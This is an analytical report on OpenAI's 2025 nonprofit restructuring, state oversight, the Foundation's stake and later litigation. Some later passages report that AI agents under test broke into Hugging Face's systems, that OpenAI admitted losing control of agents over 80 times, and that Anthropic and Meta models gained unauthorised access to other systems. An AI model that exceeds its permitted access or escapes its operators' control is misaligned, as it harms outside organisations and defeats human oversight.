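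If so, the charity's most useful asset is its power to direct a leading AI developer. Without it, a foundation with $100 billion could pay for a lot of safety research but could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Hospital sales have raised the same problem, since a grant-making foundation cannot reopen an emergency room that the new owner has closed, though another hospital may at least serve the same patients.

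The best legal authority for the letter's position is *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the coalition cited for a different point. In that case, a California appeals court held that a charity that had run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics instead, because the clinics, even if they were a good cause, were not the charity's purpose. OpenAI's December plan would have raised a similar objection, because it exchanged control over AGI for work in health care, education and science. Cy pres would not have justified the change, because OpenAI's nonprofit could still serve its original purpose by controlling its company.

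Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* noted at the time that the petition sought adequate compensation for the nonprofit, while the letter asked the attorneys general to preserve its control. Compensation alone would not let the nonprofit supervise the technology. Preserving its control would achieve little if the board could not use it against investors and staff, as it could not in 2023. Giving the control rights to a board with no ties to the company could have addressed both problems. Investors would probably have resisted this option most strongly, because they had reportedly disliked the nonprofit's control ever since its board dismissed Altman.

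### What the memorandum of understanding requires

OpenAI gave formal notice of its final plan on 10 and 13 October 2025. On 27 October it signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed not to object. The six-page MOU calls the transaction a "recapitalization", meaning a change in who holds which kinds of shares. Most of the MOU's terms cover control, safety and the state's access to information.

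The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, that give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public-benefit clause, sell its main assets, merge in a way that changes control, or create most other kinds of stock that could vote on directors.

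These rights last only while the Foundation keeps the Class N shares, and its board alone decides whether to give them up. The Foundation's power to remove directors is also not exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore remove a director for favouring the mission too strongly, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

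On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which a public benefit corporation's directors would normally have to weigh. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

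Suppose OpenAI Group wants to release a model that would earn $1 billion but might help someone attack a power grid. The directors cannot count the $1 billion in its favour, and the SSC can stop the release. If the company wants to lobby against a new AI law, the directors can generally weigh the effect on profits. Not For Private Gain singled out lobbying as a regrettable gap in its statement.

The extent of the committee's power is unclear. The MOU refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published, and provides for approval rights "consistent with current practice". Outsiders who don't know what that practice was can't easily tell whether the committee has lost powers. However, OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract that sets out the approval right, and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

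The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer. Within a year, at least one more current Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, so seven of them sat on both boards at the start, and six will if the board stays the same size. OpenAI's reason for the overlap is that separate boards might pull the organisation in different directions. That is a real risk, but a charity that controls a company sometimes needs to disagree with it. When the same people sit on both boards, they must approve a decision as company directors and then judge it as directors of the charity. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers will provide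 the annual training on these two sets of duties that the MOU requires.

Bell saw the overlap as the deal's main flaw. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she told CalMatters, in a report that KPBS (2025) carried. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). His claim seems too strong, since the board tried to do so in 2023, but the outcome of that attempt supports his doubts about the nonprofit's control.

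A majority of the company's directors must also be independent of it. The board decides who counts as independent, so it controls how strict the rule is.

**Access to technology.** The company must give the Foundation the research, models, staff and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few health-care foundations had a comparable claim on the businesses they came from.

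The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also publish its Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

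**Notice of changes.** The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and charge the Foundation their reasonable cost.

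The 21-day notice period is short compared with the 90 days California's attorney general has to review a hospital sale, and it gives the office only a right to be told. To stop a proposed change of control, the office would have to prepare a lawsuit and ask a court for an order within those three weeks. The list of events does not specifically mention giving up the Class N shares, though that would presumably count as a change of control.

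In the MOU, California's attorney general agreed not to object to the deal, relying "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and commitments. These included OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". California therefore made no finding of its own in the MOU about what the charity's interests were worth.

This wording also protects the state. The promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, and the attorney general reserves all his rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could reopen the matter with a stronger case than Missouri's regulator had against that state's Blue Cross plan. The MOU sets no fines for a breach and ends only if both sides agree in writing. The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute.

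Some of the MOU has little to do with charity law. Its opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's jobs and tax payments in California, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's promise to stay in the state among the concessions. Keeping the headquarters in California makes supervision easier, but a charity's beneficiaries have no particular interest in where its subsidiary pays taxes. An official who represents all of them should be careful about bargaining for local jobs.

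### Delaware's statement of no objection

Jennings issued her own decision on 28 October. She had sought to ensure that the safety mission came before profit, that the nonprofit kept control, and that it was treated fairly, both financially and in access to technology. Most of the commitments match California's, including the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the SSC's power to halt a release and the second separate director. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes.

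The two states differ mainly in how they describe their financial review. Delaware announced that it had hired Moelis to analyse the transaction independently. California's MOU mentions the attorney general's advisers but names no financial firm and relies on OpenAI's representation of fairness. Delaware's approach is closer to the health-care reviews, in which the state hired its own appraiser, although the public has not seen what Moelis concluded.

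Delaware is also the most natural place to bring a dispute over the directors' duties, because OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated there. After the approval, Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A lawyer in the office called the adoption of the Charter one of the key concessions.

The attorneys general obtained more than OpenAI first offered in its December plan, which would have left the nonprofit with shares but no special power over the company. The two states' share of the credit is harder to judge, because Musk's lawsuit, the coalition, former employees and the press also put pressure on OpenAI to change the plan. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general.

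### A 26 percent stake and a warrant

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion when the deal closed, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, worth about $235 billion.

The nonprofit's stake was much larger than early reports had suggested. In January 2025 the press valued it at around $30 billion, or 19 percent of the company's most recent valuation and 9 percent of the one it was then seeking. By the summer or autumn the figure under discussion had risen to $100 billion, but Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* still urged both states to refuse it.

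The final stake also exceeds the coalition's minimum of $97.4 billion, and the Foundation kept the control that Musk had offered to buy. But Musk's bid was larger as a share of the company's value, at about a third of the $300 billion valuation reported in February 2025.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but has not disclosed how many there could be, so outsiders cannot calculate the warrant's value.

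It is also somewhat unclear when the share price must meet the condition. Not For Private Gain's statement describes the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years, but OpenAI says the price is measured when the warrant expires, after 15 years. Under OpenAI's description, if the share price rose twelvefold by year ten and then fell to eight times its starting value by expiry, the Foundation would earn nothing from the warrant.

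Critics fear that the warrant could lead the SSC to favour speed over caution, because its members serve a charity that gains from a higher share price. This concern is weaker if only the price in 2040 counts, because releasing a model a few months early would then matter less. But the charity's 26 percent stake creates a similar incentive every day, as WellPoint's stock did for the California HealthCare Foundation.

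### What the charity gave up

In return, the Foundation lost its right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

OpenAI has not published the final caps or the nonprofit's exact share of profits below them, so a fair comparison is impossible. To illustrate what the answer depends on, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of profits below them, the share the press reported.

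| Total profits eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | 26 percent of the new shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the new stake is better for the charity until total profits reach about $1.3 trillion, and worse after that. The figures leave out the warrant, which might recover some of the loss, and new share issues, which would shrink the Foundation's percentage. The exchange therefore gives the charity much more money if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much less if OpenAI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the charity was created for, since its purpose is to spread the benefits of AGI.

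Reports about Microsoft suggest the caps could have mattered sooner than that. According to the coalition's petition, Microsoft's profits were apparently capped at $92 billion, but its new shares were worth $135 billion on the day the deal closed. The extra $43 billion was not simply a gift, because Microsoft also accepted a smaller percentage than the 49 percent it could previously claim. The cap may also have changed since the reports appeared. Even so, investors seem to have thought profits above the caps were a realistic possibility.

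The nonprofit also lost a claim to the technology. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, but the Foundation now has no special right to do so beyond its powers over directors and safety. Microsoft's earlier licence did not cover AGI. The new agreement lets Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until a panel or other process verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

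The Foundation announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. The resilience work clearly fits the Foundation's purpose. Curing diseases fits less closely, unless the Foundation treats it as a way to spread the benefits of AGI.

After the approval, Bell said the coalition had asked for "a fair and independent valuation" and independent governance, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. Delaware's use of Moelis may have met the first request, but neither state published a valuation of the charity's old rights, the control it kept or the warrant it received. The open letter's signers came closer to getting what they wanted. In Not For Private Gain's statement, four of the letter's supporters called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but still said the restructuring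 did not advance the charity's mission.

The table compares the review with the steps that California and other states developed for health-care conversions.

| Step | Health-care conversions | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | California's hospital law requires notice and consent before a sale, and normally gives the state 90 days | Formal notice two weeks before the MOU, after more than a year of review; no consent required by statute |
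| Hearing | At least one public meeting near the hospital | None required; outside groups sent letters and a petition |
| Valuation | State appraisers or competing bids, often with published figures | Delaware hired Moelis; neither state published a valuation |
| Independence of the recipient | California bars a for-profit buyer from appointing the charity's directors | Seven of eight Foundation directors also sat on the company's board at the start |
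| Conditions | Usually five to ten years of required services, with annual reports | No end date; limits on safety decisions, regular meetings and 21 days' notice of major changes |

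## OpenAI under state supervision since October 2025, and the position of other AI developers

In the first year after the restructuring, OpenAI kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and it added a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Outsiders know much less about the terms meant to put safety before profit, because these are carried out through unpublished contracts and private meetings. In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company over safety, but it did so under laws that apply to any business.

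### Compliance with the 2025 terms

The most detailed account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the April 2025 open letter. In September 2026 it reviewed each commitment in OpenAI's agreements with the two states. Its members are critics of OpenAI, but they credited the company where they found compliance. The table combines their findings with later events.

| Commitment | What is publicly known |
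|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | It still holds the Class N shares that carry this power |
| The headquarters stay in California | OpenAI remains in San Francisco |
| The company publishes the Charter | The Charter is on its website and still includes the promise to stop competing with and assist a safer rival |
| The SSC can halt a model's release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
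| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only manager on the board; critics question the independence of others |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | The contract is unpublished, and no oversight staff are visible |
| OpenAI works to reduce risks to teenagers | It has added protections; several states are suing over harm to young users |
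| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | It had published nothing by early September 2026, and apparently nothing by early December |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorney general's office | The meetings are private |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event has required it |

The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the missing first annual report looks overdue unless the two sides count the year differently.

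The SSC's power to delay models has had some effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. This is the best evidence so far against the view that the Foundation's control is illusory. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's wait for missing test results would show much less independence than a three-month delay that lost the company its lead over a rival. The committee also existed before the MOU, so it may have made one or both requests before the restructuring.

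Not For Private Gain was more doubtful that OpenAI had followed the rule requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant", mainly because of a security incident disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The critics argued that earlier warnings had made the break-in foreseeable.

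They also pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower policy to comply with Californian and European rules. In August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and said it would slow its training in the meantime.

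A board that cares only about safety can still misjudge a risk, so a serious accident does not prove that directors put profit first. To establish a breach, a state would need minutes or messages showing what the directors knew and why they went ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

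The committee may not have the staff to do this well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Keeping safety researchers close to the models they study makes sense, but a committee that depends on the company's staff for information may learn only what they choose to report. The Foundation's board could fix this itself, since the MOU lets it decide what help it reasonably needs from the company.

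### Directors with two roles

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board about seven weeks before the deadline. But in July the Foundation had added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also sit on the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment that appears to come from the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, made at the last minute. The complaint about timing is unfair, but the one about numbers is sound, because the two separate directors can't outvote the nine if the nine agree.

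The same critics accuse OpenAI of self-dealing. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing selling power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

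Contracts like these can be proper, since OpenAI needs chips and electricity and a director's company may offer the best terms. Under charity law, their propriety depends on whether the interested directors stayed out of the decision and whether the price was fair. Maryland's commissioner could answer such questions about CareFirst because he had its board minutes, and Bonta can demand the same kind of records. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract. OpenAI does not appear to have answered either of the critics' assessments point by point.

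The two groups disagree about whether OpenAI changed its mission. The *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain rated it compliant with the promise to leave the mission unchanged. The change seems to concern the short description in documents such as tax filings. A court would instead enforce the legal purpose, which since 2020 has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

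### The Foundation's money

By September 2026 the Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a percent of the shares' value. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out about $10 billion a year. The Foundation has a fair excuse for starting slowly, since most of its wealth is in one unlisted company and new foundations make costly mistakes when they spend before they have staff. That excuse will weaken once the Foundation can sell its shares on a stock exchange.

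Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation will pay for things that benefit the company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their ordinary business funds.

OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5 percent of their shares could involve a larger sum. OpenAI has not explained whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every investor, or transfer existing ones. If the Foundation supplied them all from a 26 percent stake, it would lose shares worth about $38 billion at the September valuation, nearly a fifth of its holding, while the other shareholders would lose nothing. An attorney general would have good reason to object, because a charity cannot simply give away assets to spare its subsidiary's investors.

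### Who may enforce the purpose: *Musk v. Altman*

Normally only the attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. Musk instead sued as a donor, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money had come without conditions and that Musk therefore had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

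The central question for Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was whether Musk's donations had created a trust. In March 2025 she indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop the company from leaving the nonprofit's control (Fortune, 2025). If they had not, Musk could not sue.

OpenAI (2025) then argued in a motion that Musk lacked standing because he had not made the cash donations himself but had sent about $38 million through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026 because such a rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). She called the evidence about the conditions unclear and left it for trial.

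Her ruling helps donors who attach specific terms to a gift, including those who give through a fund or another charity, but not donors who gave without conditions or members of the public who merely stand to benefit from a charity's work. Because it is a trial judge's decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The judge agreed that the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims were late and dismissed them, according to Fortune (2026).

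Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and he filed in 2024. According to the Daily Journal, the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he did not know of it until then. If he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

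*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance. The timing rule supports that view. When a charity changes in stages, a donor may have little harm to show early on, but may lose the right to sue by waiting to see where the changes lead.

The state has more time to sue, because California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust. A state challenge to the 2019 transfer would therefore not have been too late in 2026. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of the new evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He could have reopened it if the evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld material facts during the review,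 but he does not appear to have done so.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Bonta responded much more strongly to the security incident. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that he called AI safety "a top priority for our office" at a business conference on 30 September and said his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

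On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and kept testing models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

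Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the MOU's regular meetings were a poor substitute for documents, because company staff can attend every meeting without volunteering the records an investigator needs.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,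 published on the day of the suit, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and monitoring from the inside.

The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out has some merit. Even Not For Private Gain acknowledged that Anthropic and Meta models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it called OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. But similar failures at other companies don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's statements were misleading. The outside assessments could make the company more open, but OpenAI arranged them voluntarily and can presumably end them.

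### Why Bonta did not plead charity law

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger or obstruct the public. It does not list breach of charitable trust or breach of the MOU, although disputes under the MOU go to the same court.

One likely reason is the evidence each claim requires. To win on unfair competition, Bonta can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did. He would probably need evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew and failed to do to show a breach of charitable trust, and he says OpenAI has withheld that kind of record.

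The remedies under unfair competition and nuisance law also suit the case better. The MOU sets no fines, while the unfair competition law provides civil penalties, and a court can order a defendant to end a nuisance. Charity law is designed mainly to protect a charity's assets and purpose, through remedies such as returning money to the charity or removing its directors. But the people Bonta describes as endangered are outsiders who use internet-connected computers.

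Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position, because he is also responsible for protecting its assets. Any penalty the Foundation pays comes out of charitable funds. Even if only the company pays, the Foundation owns 26 percent of it and so bears about $260 million of every $1 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would cost the charity less and serve its mission better, which gives Bonta a reason to put the order ahead of the money.

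Charity law gave the states the most leverage when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Blue Cross of California likewise made its largest offer when it needed a second approval. Once a deal has closed, a state must prove a violation, and a general law with penalties may be easier to use than charity law. This reading is tentative because the lawsuit is new and Bonta could still bring a charity claim. He might also have avoided such a claim because it would draw attention to weaknesses in an agreement he negotiated.

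Other officials have relied on similar laws, which apply whether or not a company was ever a charity. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI, including the Foundation, under that state's deceptive trade practices act. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *Report Card*.

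### Proposed conversion laws and a stock-market listing

California has not extended its hospital and health-plan laws to AI. A 2025 bill, AB 501, would have restricted conversions by nonprofit AI developers, but its author, Assemblymember Diane Papan, replaced the text that April with provisions on aircraft liens. Ballot initiatives aimed at OpenAI's restructuring do not appear to have become law either. The next AI charity that wants to convert will therefore be subject to the same general law as OpenAI.

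OpenAI's next major change may be a stock-market listing. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Later reports suggested it might list in 2027 or sooner.

Selling ordinary shares to the public does not by itself require 21 days' notice to California. OpenAI could probably list without giving notice if the Foundation kept its Class N rights and the company's mission stayed the same. The sale would still dilute the Foundation's financial stake. If the company issued new shares equal to a tenth of those outstanding, a 26 percent stake would fall to 23.6 percent. The Foundation's power to appoint directors would not change.

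Notice would be necessary if bankers or large investors wanted the Foundation to accept weaker rights. A delay can do serious harm to a company about to sell shares, so the state would regain much of its 2025 leverage during those three weeks. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing. Investors should want this too, since they need to know who can dismiss the board and who can stop a product.

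A listing would also give the Foundation's shares a public price, but that price would not include the value of control. A state would still need its own appraiser if the Foundation agreed to give up its Class N shares.

### Developers that never were charities

Charity law applied to OpenAI because it began as a charity, taking donations and building its technology for a charitable purpose. The precedent applies to other AI nonprofits that have done the same. If METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, moved its software and staff into a company that investors could own, an attorney general could ask what the charity received in return. An attorney general could ask the same of a charitable university that sold its AI laboratory.

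The law on nonprofit conversions does not apply to Anthropic, which was founded as a public benefit corporation and sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its investors bought stakes in a for-profit company, and its promise to benefit humanity is part of that company's charter. If it abandoned the promise, there would be no charitable assets to value, no conversion foundation to endow and no role for cy pres. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter.

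A public benefit corporation (PBC) can openly drop its mission by becoming an ordinary corporation. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's company are both incorporated, a majority of the voting shares can generally approve the change. xAI, Musk's AI company, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024, without having to pay a charity.

A PBC can also keep its stated mission but neglect it. Delaware law largely lets directors decide how to balance public benefit against profit. To challenge that balance in court, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore makes such a lawsuit easier to bring, but most investors with $2 million in a company are more likely to object to low profits than to neglect of the mission.

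Anthropic has a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust's role is somewhat like the OpenAI Foundation's, but Anthropic designed it without negotiating its powers with any attorney general, and no MOU requires the company to warn a state before weakening them.

Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and argues that these differences matter less than they seem because all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. Their need for capital makes this plausible. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. But Kolter's testimony is some evidence that a nonprofit committee can delay a product, though nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much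 those delays cost.

A state can still act against a developer that was never a charity. It can sue if the company misleads customers about safety or if its testing endangers the public, as Bonta alleges of OpenAI. It can also enforce safety laws such as SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, under which a large developer of any corporate form faces penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. Investors and regulators can also act if a listed company misstates its mission or risks when it sells shares.

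None of these laws stops a company from openly dropping a voluntary commitment. If a developer announces that it will no longer delay models for safety beyond what the law requires, it has not deceived customers and investors who read the announcement, and it has weakened its safety policy without breaking it. A charity's directors would have less freedom to do this, because an attorney general could ask a court to hold them to the charity's purpose.

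A state could obtain similar commitments from an ordinary company by settling a lawsuit. If Bonta's case ends in an agreement on outside audits or limits on testing, California could seek the same terms from Anthropic or Alphabet after a comparable incident. The state would first need a credible claim that the company had broken the law, whereas in 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to its deal.
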